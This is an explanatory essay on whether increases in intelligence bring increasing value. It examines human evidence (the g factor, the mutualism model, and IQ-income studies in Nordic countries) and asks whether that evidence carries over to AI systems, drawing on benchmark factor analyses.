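# How much more intelligence is worth: the human evidence and whether it applies to AI

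## The question and the argument behind it

People who study AI disagree about the value of further increases in intelligence. Some think each increase is worth more than the last, while others think humans are already near the point where more intelligence adds little.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, takes the first view in *Three Observations* (2025), where he writes that the value of steady gains in intelligence grows faster than exponentially. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine ability, leans toward the second. In posts from March 2026 that the economist Noah Smith quotes on his blog, Noahpinion, Chollet compared raising intelligence to making a ball rounder. Both sides could cite events from that year. An AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a mathematical problem open for 87 years, yet Smith found that employment was largely undisturbed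 and productivity growth was decent but unremarkable.

Nobody has long experience of minds above the human level, so people usually reason from humans. They argue that intelligence gave our species its position on Earth and that cleverer people tend to do better in life, so machines with even more intelligence should be worth even more. Most people who make this argument leave out some of its steps.

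### The terms

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many kinds of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had almost none, since it could not even play checkers. AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go, was somewhat more general because variants of its algorithm also played excellent chess and did well at Atari video games. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* gives these examples and recommends judging generality by how much a mind can learn rather than how much it knows. It compares two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes she needs, while Beth studies the map. Alice may reach the hardware store faster, but Beth can drive anywhere and could help lay out a new street.

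This definition has to leave out success. If power counted as intelligence, more intelligence would bring more power by definition, and there would be nothing to investigate. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed a more ambitious definition, "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning skill at steering events towards preferred outcomes in many fields without wasting calculation. A looser version equates intelligence with the ability to achieve one's goals. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, objected that by this standard Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

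Psychologists compare people's abilities with IQ tests. An IQ score gives a person's rank in a population, on a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 15. A person with an IQ of 115, one standard deviation above the mean, outscores about 84% of people, and a person with an IQ of 130 outscores about 98%. The scores rank people but do not measure how far apart their abilities are, so a score of 130 does not mean 30% more intelligence than a score of 100.

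People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. For instance, a pupil with a large vocabulary is more likely than most to be good at completing number series. Statisticians extract a common factor, called g, from many such scores. This factor describes how people differ from one another. General intelligence is a broader idea, because it also covers the difference between people and mice, and we can ask about the general intelligence of a machine that has never taken a test.

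The returns to intelligence are the change in a valued outcome when intelligence rises. In a hypothetical case, moving from an IQ of 100 to 115 adds $6,000 to a worker's yearly pay. Returns are diminishing if the next 15 points add $4,000 and increasing if they add $9,000. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants people to get used to asking "how much does being smarter help with this task ..."

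Whether returns diminish also depends on how intelligence is measured. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that any two measures that rank minds in the same order are formally valid, even if one is more informative. Gains that accelerate on one scale can level off on the other, so a claim about increasing or diminishing returns is only meaningful if it specifies the scale.

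Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI model. Building a larger model from more text takes more training compute, while letting the finished model work on a proof for an hour instead of a minute takes more inference compute.

Private value is what a gain is worth to whoever has it, and social value is what it is worth to everyone combined. Patel gives the case of Richard Trevithick, who invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty, although Britain profited greatly from having many people like him. Private value can also exceed social value. A lawyer slightly cleverer than her opponent wins the case and earns the fee, but her client gains what the other client loses.

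### From resources to value

People discussing returns to intelligence often conflate three relationships, each with its own shape: how ability depends on resources, how performance on tasks depends on ability, and how value depends on performance.

For machines, the resources are chiefly compute, data and the work of the people who write the algorithms. *Three Observations* says that a model's intelligence rises roughly with the logarithm of the resources put into it, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. Yudkowsky describes a similar pattern in chess programs, where exponential increases in computing power bring steady gains in how many moves ahead a program can search and in its Elo rating, a scale on which a given gap between two players always means the same odds. Better algorithms can achieve a higher rating with less computing power. Deep Blue was rated around 2,700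 and ran on 11.8 billion operations per second, while a later program, Deep Rybka 3, reached 3,202 on 2.4 billion.

How ability turns into performance depends on the task. The post *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* models the chance of success at any one task as an S-shaped curve, near zero while the task is too hard, steep in the middle, and flat once success is almost certain. Extra ability therefore helps most with tasks at the edge of what a mind can do, and little with those far out of reach or already mastered. In tasks with many steps, the chances multiply. Someone who gets each step right 99% of the time completes 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% for someone who gets each step right 99.9% of the time. A small improvement on each step can therefore decide whether a long project succeeds. On other tasks, such as forecasting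 elections, part of the outcome may be random, and the curve would then level off well below certainty.

People most easily forget the last relation, from performance to value. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats it separately in an economic model of research. The model has one term for how well machines perform their tasks. Jones uses this term, along with everything else the research needs, to derive how fast a field advances, and then values the advance, for example by the healthy years of life that a treatment adds. Amodei illustrates the underlying point with an air force, where hiring more pilots does not help much if the planes have run out.

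In symbols, let R stand for resources, A for ability, P for performance and V for value. For small changes, the overall return is the product of three slopes:

dV/dR = (dA/dR) × (dP/dA) × (dV/dP)

If any one of them is zero, the product is zero, however steep the others are.

A hypothetical doctor in a remote clinic often has to tell apart two infections with the same symptoms. A few months of extra training sharply improve her diagnostic reasoning, and she now names the right infection 95 times in 100 instead of 70. But the clinic stocks only one drug, which works equally well against both infections, and every patient already received it before her training, so no more patients recover than before. Here the first and second relations are steep and the last is flat. If a supplier then delivers a new drug that works far better against one of the infections, the doctor's skill starts to save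 lives, even though it hasn't changed since her training.

People who speak of diminishing returns can therefore mean different things. Altman thinks each additional unit of compute adds less ability, but he expects each further gain in ability to add more value. Others may expect machines to become far more able but doubt that the extra ability will be worth much to the economy.

A separate question is whether AI systems can use their ability to increase that ability further. Yudkowsky mainly addresses this question, and borrows a number from nuclear physics, k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron in a reactor produces. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The pessimistic case for AI supposes that an amount of work w on self-improvement yields a gain of only log(w). If w is 1,000 and the logarithm is base 2, the gain is 9.97. Adding that gain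 to the work raises the next gain only to 9.98, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. The optimistic case starts from human evolution, where later gains in ability do not seem to have taken exponentially more time than earlier ones. Yudkowsky himself holds that these and other examples describe different processes, and that nobody should expect a "single grand law" of returns to cover them all.

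### The argument in six premises

Written out in full, the argument from humans to machines needs six premises:

1. General intelligence is a quantity that minds have more or less of.
2. Among people, more of it is worth more, without levelling off.
3. The step from apes to humans shows very large gains from having more of it.
4. Nothing outside the mind soon caps those gains.
5. Compute adds the same quantity to machines.
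6. The relation between intelligence and value among humans holds beyond the human range.

If all six are true, adding compute should keep producing large gains in value. Any one of them could be false even if the other five are true. That would remove or weaken the support that the human evidence gives this conclusion, but it would not prove that smarter machines are worth little, since there may be other reasons to value them.

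Minds might have many abilities that do not rise together. If so, "more intelligent" has no single meaning, and we would have to ask about the returns to each ability separately. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against placing AI systems on a single line from low to high intelligence. They expect these systems to combine superhuman capacities in some domains with subhuman performance in others. *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?* defends the idea that generality comes in degrees, but its authors grant that they have no formal way to measure it.

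If the benefits of intelligence level off among people, the extrapolation to machines starts from a curve that is already flattening. The benefits could also be real but go only to the individual. If cleverer people simply won a fixed number of good positions that others would otherwise have held, each person would gain from being cleverer than the rest, but nobody would gain if everyone became cleverer at once. Patel, drawing on the economist Garett Jones, describes the opposite pattern, in which IQ is only modestly linked to a person's income but strongly linked to how well whole nations do. In that case, individual pay would understate what intelligence is worth.

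The comparison with apes could mislead for a different reason. Yudkowsky thinks that humans, with roughly four times the cortical volume of chimpanzees, get more than four times the real-world return on their intelligence in many important senses. But many other things changed as humans evolved, including cumulative culture, which is knowledge that builds up across generations because people learn from one another. If culture produced most of the gains, the comparison mainly measures the value of learning from a large, old society, and a more intelligent mind on its own might not make similar gains.

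Amodei lists several limits outside intelligence itself: experiments on living cells can't be hurried, some data do not exist, chaotic systems are hard to predict, laws and habits change slowly, and physics makes some things impossible. Persuasion's *Superintelligence Isn’t Enough* says the binding constraint on economic growth is the difficulty of building physical objects. If such limits bind soon, machines could become much more able while the value of their work barely changes. But the limits might only delay the gains. Amodei expects very capable systems to find ways around many of them in time, though not around the laws of physics.

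Compute might produce something other than general intelligence, such as skill at the particular tasks in a model's training, or just greater speed and more copies. We could not then use evidence about clever people to value the compute, which might still be worth a great deal. Smith argues in Noahpinion that the most obvious advantage of machine intelligence is that companies can copy it by building more data centres. A very large workforce of copies could transform an economy even if no copy were cleverer than a person. To estimate that effect, we would look at what happens when an economy gains workers or machinery, rather than when a worker gains IQ points.

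The remaining premise concerns intelligence above the human range, for which there are no human data. If the bell curve held all the way out, the highest IQ among eight billion people would be about 195. *Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* projects machine IQs of perhaps 300 to 500 for the early 2030s, unless AI greatly speeds up its own development, with the caveat that the IQ scale may not extend that far. A score of 300 is more than 13 standard deviations above the mean and corresponds to no rank in any population that has ever lived. Above the human range, the curve relating intelligence to its worth could bend up or down, and even perfect knowledge of what intelligence is worth to people would not tell us which.

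## Whether general intelligence is a single quantity

The main evidence that general intelligence is a single quantity in people is that those who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The British psychologist Charles Spearman discovered this in 1904. John Carroll later re-analysed more than 400 studies from the twentieth century, including some by researchers who had reported no general factor. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reports that Carroll found positive correlations and a general component in all of them.

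### How researchers extract g

To extract g, a researcher gives several tests to many people and calculates the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means that a higher score on one test always comes with a proportionally higher score on the other. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures as much of the variation between people as possible. This sum is called the first principal component, and a person's value on it estimates their g.

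If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.4, the first principal component captures 55% of the variation in scores. For k tests that all correlate at r, the share is (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. The 55% overstates what the tests have in common, because the first component would capture 25% even if the four tests were unrelated. A related method, factor analysis, counts only the variation the tests share, which is 40% in this example. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* reports similar results for four tests from a large British health study. The correlations ran from 0.30 to 0.41, and the two methods gave 55% and 40%.

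Deary and colleagues also say that g usually explains about 40% of the variation in test scores. The other 60% comes from narrower abilities such as memory or speed, from skills specific to one test, and from measurement error. If g explains 40% of the variation on a test, the scores of people with the same g still have a standard deviation of about 12 points, compared with 15 in the whole population.

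The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that the statistical method would produce g from any data. Deary and colleagues say he was wrong, because the method would have shown several factors of similar size if the tests had fallen into unrelated clusters. The choice of tests also matters less than one might expect. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites research in which g factors from separately designed sets of tests correlated above 0.95.

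### What g might be

None of this explains why the scores correlate. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to read a common factor. It may be a real cause of the scores, as temperature is the reason several thermometers agree. Or it may only summarise them, as an economic index summarises numbers that tend to move together but doesn't cause any company to do well. Psychologists who think g is like temperature have suggested brain size, working memory and mental processing speed as the underlying cause, but none has won general acceptance.

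At least two explanations for the correlations between test scores don't require a general ability. Godfrey Thomson proposed in 1916 that each test draws on many small mental processes. Any two tests share some of those processes, so people who do well on one test will tend to do well on the other.

The mutualism model instead supposes that abilities help one another grow. A child with a large vocabulary can follow more explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out what new words mean. The model borrows its mathematics from ecology, where species in the same habitat can support each other. For two abilities, x₁ and x₂, the growth of the first is:

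dx₁/dt = a₁x₁(1 − x₁/K₁) + a₁Mx₁x₂/K₁

Here a₁ is a growth rate, K₁ is the limit that a person's genes and environment set for that ability alone, and M is how much the other ability helps. Growth stops when x₁ = K₁ + Mx₂, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the other.

If M = 0.2, a person with a limit of 10 for both vocabulary and reasoning ends up at 12.5 on each. A person with a limit of 14 for vocabulary and 10 for reasoning reaches 16.7 in vocabulary and also does better in reasoning, at 13.3. If the two limits are unrelated across a population and vary equally, the final abilities still correlate at about 0.38, even though no single cause made some people better at both. That correlation is within the range of the British data.

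Van der Maas and colleagues show that a mutualism model in which every ability helps every other equally predicts exactly the same correlations as a model with one common cause. Researchers therefore cannot distinguish mutualism from a real general ability with a single round of testing, and have to follow people over time.

*Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* (Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues, 2017) did this with 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests again about 18 months later. Those who started with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who started as better reasoners gained more vocabulary. Mutualism fitted these changes much better than a single growing g did, and better than the theory that reasoning helps people acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve reasoning. *Mutualistic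 Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8.

These results support mutualism, but they cover only two abilities, and neither team raised one ability experimentally to see whether the other rose too. The psychologist Gilles Gignac objects that the general factor is already stable at age three, when mutual support has had little time to build up correlations. Van der Maas and a colleague have disputed the premise of that objection. Shared processes, mutual support and some general cause could all contribute to the correlations.

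If g is a single quantity, like temperature, it makes sense to extrapolate to a mind with much more of it. But if g is a summary of many abilities, like an economic index, it is useful only while those abilities remain correlated. They are correlated in people because of how people develop. Machines develop differently, so their abilities may not be correlated in the same way.

### Abilities at the top of the range

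Spearman also suggested that abilities correlate less among people with high scores. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns, although it concerns correlations between tests, not what intelligence is worth. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns*, combined 408 studies from 106 articles spanning a century and found that the average correlation falls as ability rises.

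The effect seems to be small. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* points out that only a little more than half of the studies in that review directly confirmed it. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman’s law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages 7, 9 and 10. The first component explained more of the variation in the lower-scoring half at every age, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

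Perhaps g predicts less at the top of the ability range. Hajovsky, Niileksela and colleagues (2023), in *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, divided American schoolchildren into the lowest quarter, the middle half and the top quarter by general ability. In predicting how well the children read, g counted for relatively more in the lowest quarter, while narrower abilities counted for relatively more in the other two groups.

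If this pattern continues at higher levels of ability, a single score describes very able people less well than it describes average people. This is a problem for extrapolating to machines, because the extrapolation starts from the top of the human range.

### Rank, amount and the shape of a curve

Even if g is a fair summary of human ability, an IQ score only ranks a person relative to others. If everyone else improved, her score would fall even though she could still solve the same problems.

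Ranks can also mislead us about whether returns to intelligence increase or diminish. Imagine three workers with IQs of 100, 115 and 130 who produce 1, 2 and 4 units of value. The first 15 points add 1 unit and the next 15 add 2, so returns appear to be increasing. But if the same workers solve 10, 20 and 40 problems an hour, and we use that rate to measure their intelligence, each extra problem adds 0.1 units and returns are constant. Both scales put the workers in the same order, and a third scale with that order could make returns diminish.

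We can avoid the difficulty by comparing value with resources. Say three AI models produce the same 1, 2 and 4 units of value and cost $1 million, $10 million and $100 million to train. The second model adds 1 unit for an extra $9 million, or 0.11 units per million dollars. The third adds 2 more units for an extra $90 million, or 0.02 units per million dollars. Returns per dollar fall by four-fifths, whether we score the models' ability as 100, 115 and 130 or as 10, 20 and 40.

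The formula for the overall return shows why. If we double every ability score, each dollar buys twice as many points (dA/dR doubles), but each point improves performance half as much (dP/dA halves), so the overall return stays the same. The effects of more complicated changes of scale cancel in the same way.

Altman claims that intelligence rises with the logarithm of resources and that value rises faster than exponentially with intelligence. Together, these claims imply that each tenfold increase in resources multiplies value by a larger factor than the last one did. Value grows faster than resources only when that factor exceeds ten. People could check this against data without agreeing on a scale of intelligence.

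### Common factors in AI benchmarks

Researchers have applied Spearman's method to AI, with large language models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of tests. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two early attempts. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other, both higher than in the British data on people. But the researchers disagreed about the structure underlying these correlations, and one team separated three factors.

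Later studies mostly favour one large factor. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports that a single factor fits the scores on a public leaderboard, although some benchmarks with similar content, such as mathematics questions, remain correlated after accounting for that factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation.

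Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among the 19 with results on all five of his core benchmarks, the first component captured 90% of the variation. Some of this reflects progress, since newer models generally do better than older ones across the benchmarks. When he removed the trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

The factor may also be weakening. On four benchmarks, its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, when most developers were making similar models larger. It was 64% among models released from September 2024 onwards, which include the first ones trained to reason at length before answering. The later group has only four models, so Krakauer treats the drop as tentative.

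These shares are larger than the human ones, but they do not show that machines have more of a general ability than people do. Developers train their models on overlapping text, spend more on each generation and aim at the same well-known benchmarks, all of which would make scores rise together. Similarly, richer cities tend to have more museums, hospitals and metro lines, but we would not conclude that cities have a general ability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) likewise calls the analogy with human testing mathematical rather than cognitive.

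A common factor among models is also weak evidence of how models compare with people. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, including GPT-5, tests that psychologists designed for humans. In one test, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid reopening empty ones. The eleven human participants mainly had trouble remembering where they had looked, and they scored about 98% when they were given a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder version with pictures. GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the pictures. Across all the tests, only two of the ten models had difficulty with the same conditions as people.

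### Uneven abilities

More recent models are uneven in the same way. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered all four variants correctly four times each in only 86% of the groups.

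On that stricter measure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 97.5% on mathematics and the manipulation of symbols and 69.9% on vision. People did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and reasoning. Across 19 kinds of question, the accuracy of people and the accuracy of models had a correlation of −0.64, so the kinds that were easy for people tended to be hard for models. This is compatible with a strong common factor among models, because the factor describes which models do better than others, not which questions are hard.

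The exam probably exaggerates how uneven the models are, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. The models are also improving in their weak areas. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% on vision, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2%.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this sort of mind "strange intelligence", as opposed to the familiar human kind. They define general intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve many kinds of goals in many kinds of environments. To reduce this to one number, we would have to list all the goals and environments and weight each one, and they argue that any such choice is arbitrary. For every formula that gives a precise score, another that is about equally plausible gives a very different score.

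For example, system A might score 90 in mathematics and 40 in vision, while system B scores 60 and 80. If mathematics counts for three-quarters of the total, A wins by 77.5 to 65, but if the two count equally, B wins by 70 to 65. The ranking depends on the weights, and neither set of weights is the correct one.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an absurd mistake does not show that a system lacks intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. They also argue that a high score on an IQ test does not show that a machine has broad abilities. IQ scores are known to go along with other abilities only in humans.

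They also cite the psychologist Howard Gardner for the view that different human skills correlate poorly, which is hard to reconcile with the positive correlations Carroll found in every study. But their argument about machines does not depend on Gardner's view, because human abilities could be closely linked even if machine abilities are not.

The argument from humans needs a measure of intelligence that is separate from economic worth, so weighting abilities by their value would not provide one. A hospital buying a system to read X-rays knows how much vision matters to it, and an economist could weight every task by what people would pay to have it done, but the total would measure what the system is worth.

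### Are humans general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, go further and deny that even people have general intelligence. They argue that humans are specialists in the tasks that mattered for survival, and seem general only because we can't perceive what we are unable to do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, but programs that aren't especially hard to write play far better. In their view, he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

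Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to act well in every possible environment. They say a human brain could learn anything a computer can compute, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people always have limited time and memory, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

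Both sides accept that people can learn a great deal but have firm limits. They disagree about which tasks to count when judging how general human intelligence is. Humans, like every other system, are narrow when measured against all possible problems. Chollet, who defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into new skills, also calls human intelligence general only in a limited sense.

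The value of intelligence depends on the tasks people want done, and humans can do a wide range of those. People have learned to do surgery and write software, although they did not evolve to do either. The chess example is also more about level than range. It shows that human skill at chess has a low limit, but Carlsen can also learn to cook or speak another language, which a chess program can't. Still, if human abilities cover only a small part of what is possible, AI systems may improve in ways in which people barely differ from one another, and we could not then learn what those improvements are worth by studying clever people.

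### Exceeding without a scale

In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept much of this criticism. They answer no to the title's question, and grant that more computing hardware will not always produce a smarter system and that more intelligence will not always bring more power. But they deny that any of this protects humans from being far surpassed. The intelligence of animals is not a single quantity either, and humans are still far ahead of chimpanzees.

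The logic of this reply is sound. Suppose we add a system C to the earlier example, with 95 in mathematics and 85 in vision. It beats both A and B on each task, so it scores higher overall whatever weights we choose. A mind that is better at nearly everything is more intelligent on nearly any reasonable measure, even if no measure is the right one. Whether AI systems will become better than people at nearly everything is a separate question. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages as long as human and machine minds have different designs.

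However, the reply lets us say only that C is ahead of A and B, not how far ahead, and the argument from humans needs those distances to draw a curve of returns. No point on a human scale of intelligence corresponds to C, so to estimate what a system like it would be worth, we would have to look at the tasks it can do and the resources it takes to build and run.

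## What higher ability is worth to the person who has it

The second premise of the argument from humans is that more intelligence is worth more to people, without levelling off. For people, researchers have a common set of tests and can compare the scores with how test-takers fared decades later. Most of the relevant studies follow pay, savings, education and health, so they measure private value, meaning the value to the person who has the ability.

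### Across the ordinary range

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) tested the common belief that ability stops helping, or even starts to do harm, above an IQ of about 100 or 120. It used data going back to 1957 on 48,558 people from four American and British studies. Each study recorded ability in youth and then followed people's work, education, health and social lives.

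Brown and colleagues found that most outcomes either improved steadily with ability or hardly depended on it, and they found no score at which more ability stopped helping. A straight line explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the variation between people, depending on the outcome. A curve explained only another 0.1% on average, and the larger bends did not reappear in other cohorts or later surveys.

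That 0.1% average across the four cohorts is evidence against a plateau at an IQ of 120, but it doesn't rule out one at 130 or higher. Suppose ability explains a quarter of the variation in an outcome. If its benefit stopped completely at 120, a line with a bend there would explain about 0.7% more of the variation than a straight line. If the benefit stopped at 130, the bend would add only about 0.1%, because so few people score higher than that. On a bell curve, about 1,100 of the 48,558 people would have IQs above 130, and about 65 would be above 145.

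The benefits are also modest next to everything else that affects people's lives. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, followed 5,858 people born in Britain in the same week of 1970, who took eight tests at age 10 and reported their finances at 46. Ability had a correlation of 0.13 with savings and 0.21 with household income, which means it accounted for only about 4% of the variation in income. A person one standard deviation above the mean in ability still had about £7,800 more household income than the average of £42,300.

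Most financial outcomes kept rising or falling with ability, and savings rose faster at the top. Debt was an exception, since people of middling ability owed the most. Gladstone and Barrett suggest that people with low ability may find it harder to get credit and those with high ability may not need it. The British cohort is also one of the four that Brown and colleagues used, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently.

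Whether returns look constant or increasing depends partly on whether we measure them in percentages or dollars. *Monetary Valuation of Children’s Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations* reviews American estimates of how pay rises with test scores. Two from the mid-1990s were 1.8% and 2.4% per IQ point, and the figure from a later analysis was 2%. At 2% per point, if a worker with an IQ of 100 earns $50,000, a similar worker with an IQ of 115 earns about $67,300 and one with an IQ of 130 earns about $90,600. The first 15 points add $17,300 and the next 15 add $23,300, although the percentage increase is the same. An extra thousand dollars usually matters less to someone who is already rich, so the benefit to the worker could still diminish as IQ rises.

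Pay also leaves out some of the value of ability to the person who has it. In *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets*, Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) studied Swedish men born between 1951 and 1975. In percentage terms, the men's income from interest, dividends and asset sales rose almost three times as steeply with ability as their earnings from work. The gap stayed large after the economists adjusted for education, occupation, savings and inheritance. When they compared brothers, income from these sources still rose more than twice as steeply as earnings.

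How much employers pay for ability can also change over time. *Evolving Returns to Personality* (2024) finds, in data on half a million Finnish men, that cognitive skills lost some of their value between 2001 and 2015 for men in their late thirties, while traits such as extraversion and conscientiousness together gained value. But in Sweden, Bastani and colleagues found that the link between ability and earnings from work was stable over 25 years. Even a perfectly measured human curve therefore describes what one economy paid for ability at one time.

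### Top earners in three countries

Sweden, Finland and Norway tested most young men for military service, and researchers can link the scores to later earnings. This gives far more data on high earners than the American and British cohorts do, but the results conflict.

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) found that average ability among Swedish men rises with their wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, ability levels off, and the top 1% of earners score slightly lower than the men just below them. The pattern for prestigious occupations was similar but weaker. Linköping University (2023) gives the example of accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament, whose jobs differ in prestige in ways unrelated to their test scores.

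Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (online 2024, print 2025) found the opposite in *Steeper at the Top*. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top*, average ability in Finland and Norway rises most steeply with income among the highest earners. Some men with high scores earned very little, but almost none of the top earners had very low scores.

| | Keuschnigg and colleagues | Bratsberg and colleagues |
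|---|---|---|
| Country | Sweden | Finland and Norway |
| Men studied | 59,387 | Over 350,000 in each country |
| Income | Wages over 11 years, centred on age 40 | Earnings at ages 35 to 45 |
| Ability of the highest earners | About 1 standard deviation above the mean | About 1 standard deviation above median earners |
| Shape of the curve at the top | Flat, then slightly down | Steepest part of the curve |

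The two studies use different baselines, but their estimates of the very highest earners' ability are roughly the same. Their estimates differ for men who earn well but are below the top 1%. In Sweden these men are as able as the top 1%, while in Finland and Norway they are clearly less able.

*On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö 2023), an early draft that uses only the Finnish data, compares the Finnish curve with the Swedish one. In both countries, average ability is nearly flat up to about the 40th percentile of earnings and then climbs, and the curves look very similar until the top tenth of earners. In Finland, men at the 80th percentile of earnings were on average at about the 60th percentile of test scores, men at the 90th were at about the 68th, and men in the top 1% were at the 80th. Among Finnish men in the top 1% of earners, 29% scored in the highest of the test's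 nine bands. In Sweden, the share of men in that band is flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of earnings and then falls steeply.

### Why the results differ

Nobody has found the reason, and Terviö calls it a mystery. Some possible explanations are easy to dismiss. The Swedish researchers used the military's nine score bands, but when Terviö replaced the Finnish bands with much finer scores, the curve kept almost the same shape. The Finnish statistics office also replaces every wage in the top 1% with the group's median, but this hides differences among the highest earners, so it would tend to flatten the Finnish curve at the top rather than steepen it.

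*IQ & Income*, an anonymous blog post, suggests that ability takes time to raise earnings. In the Swedish paper, too, ability rises more clearly with earnings 20 years into a career than 10 years in. But the main Swedish result already uses wages centred on age 40, almost the same age range as the Finnish data, so career stage seems unlikely to explain much of the gap.

The way the Swedish paper selected its men is a more promising explanation. Wash Park Prophet's *Are the best-paying jobs with the highest prestige done by individuals* (2023) quotes the paper's rules. The paper started with the 670,203 men who entered full employment between 1991 and 2003, and kept only the 9% who had a result from the compulsory test and a complete 11-year record of wages. Terviö also tried requiring complete records, which left 336,000 Finnish men and hardly changed the curve.

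But the rule about when men started work may matter more. A man born in 1962 had to enter full employment at about 29 or later to be in the Swedish sample. If the rule left out many able men who began lucrative careers at 24, it would lower the average ability among the sample's top earners. This is only a possibility, which a larger Swedish sample could confirm or rule out.

Swedish men may also differ in how they take their income. Bastani and Waldenström (2022), in *The Ability Gradient in Tax responsiveness*, found that men in the top tenth by ability responded twice as strongly as the average man to a jump in the Swedish tax rate, partly because able business owners shifted income to avoid the higher rate. If the ablest high earners take more of their income as dividends, a ranking by wages will place them too low. However, Finnish business owners have similar incentives, and leaving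 business income out of the Finnish data made little difference.

Another possible explanation, which no one has shown to be true, is that future top earners in Sweden didn't try as hard on the test. Sweden tested men before service began, including many who never served, while Finland tested conscripts in their first weeks. Careless answers would lower the scores of able men and weaken the measured link between ability and earnings. But they would produce the Swedish curve only if they were concentrated among men who later reached the top tenth of earners.

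Perhaps Swedish employers really do pay differently at the top. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You’re So Rich, You Must*, found that pay in Swedish finance rose sharply over several decades although workers there did not become more talented, either on average or at the top. They conclude that finance workers capture rents, meaning pay above what their skills would earn elsewhere. Such pay would weaken the link between ability and top earnings. But to explain the difference between the countries, it would also have to be rarer in Finland and Norway, and Terviö cannot think of a mechanism that would make them so different from Sweden.

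The Finnish and Norwegian results deserve more weight because they come from two countries and much broader samples. At the least, they show that a plateau among top earners is not a general feature of labour markets, even in countries with similar institutions.

We can't learn much about exceptional ability from any of the three countries. The military tests sort scores into bands half a standard deviation wide, except for the top and bottom bands, which are open-ended. *How intelligence and emotional control are related to suicidal behavior*, which uses the Swedish test, gives the top band as an IQ above 126. About 4% of people score that high, and a man with an IQ of 130 gets the same result as a man with an IQ of 160. Some of the men in the top band were also there partly by luck, because the test isn't perfectly reliable. When 107 men retook it one to three years later, the correlation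 between their two scores was 0.81.

The finer Finnish scores come from 120 multiple-choice questions, and Terviö divides them into percentiles. His top group is everyone above an IQ of about 135. The steepening he finds is therefore among the highest-scoring few per cent of men, and we can't tell from it whether someone at 160 earns more than someone at 140.

### The ability of high earners and the earnings of the able

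Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by wages and then looked at their ability. To find out what ability is worth, we have to sort people by ability and then look at their earnings, which can give the opposite impression of the same data.

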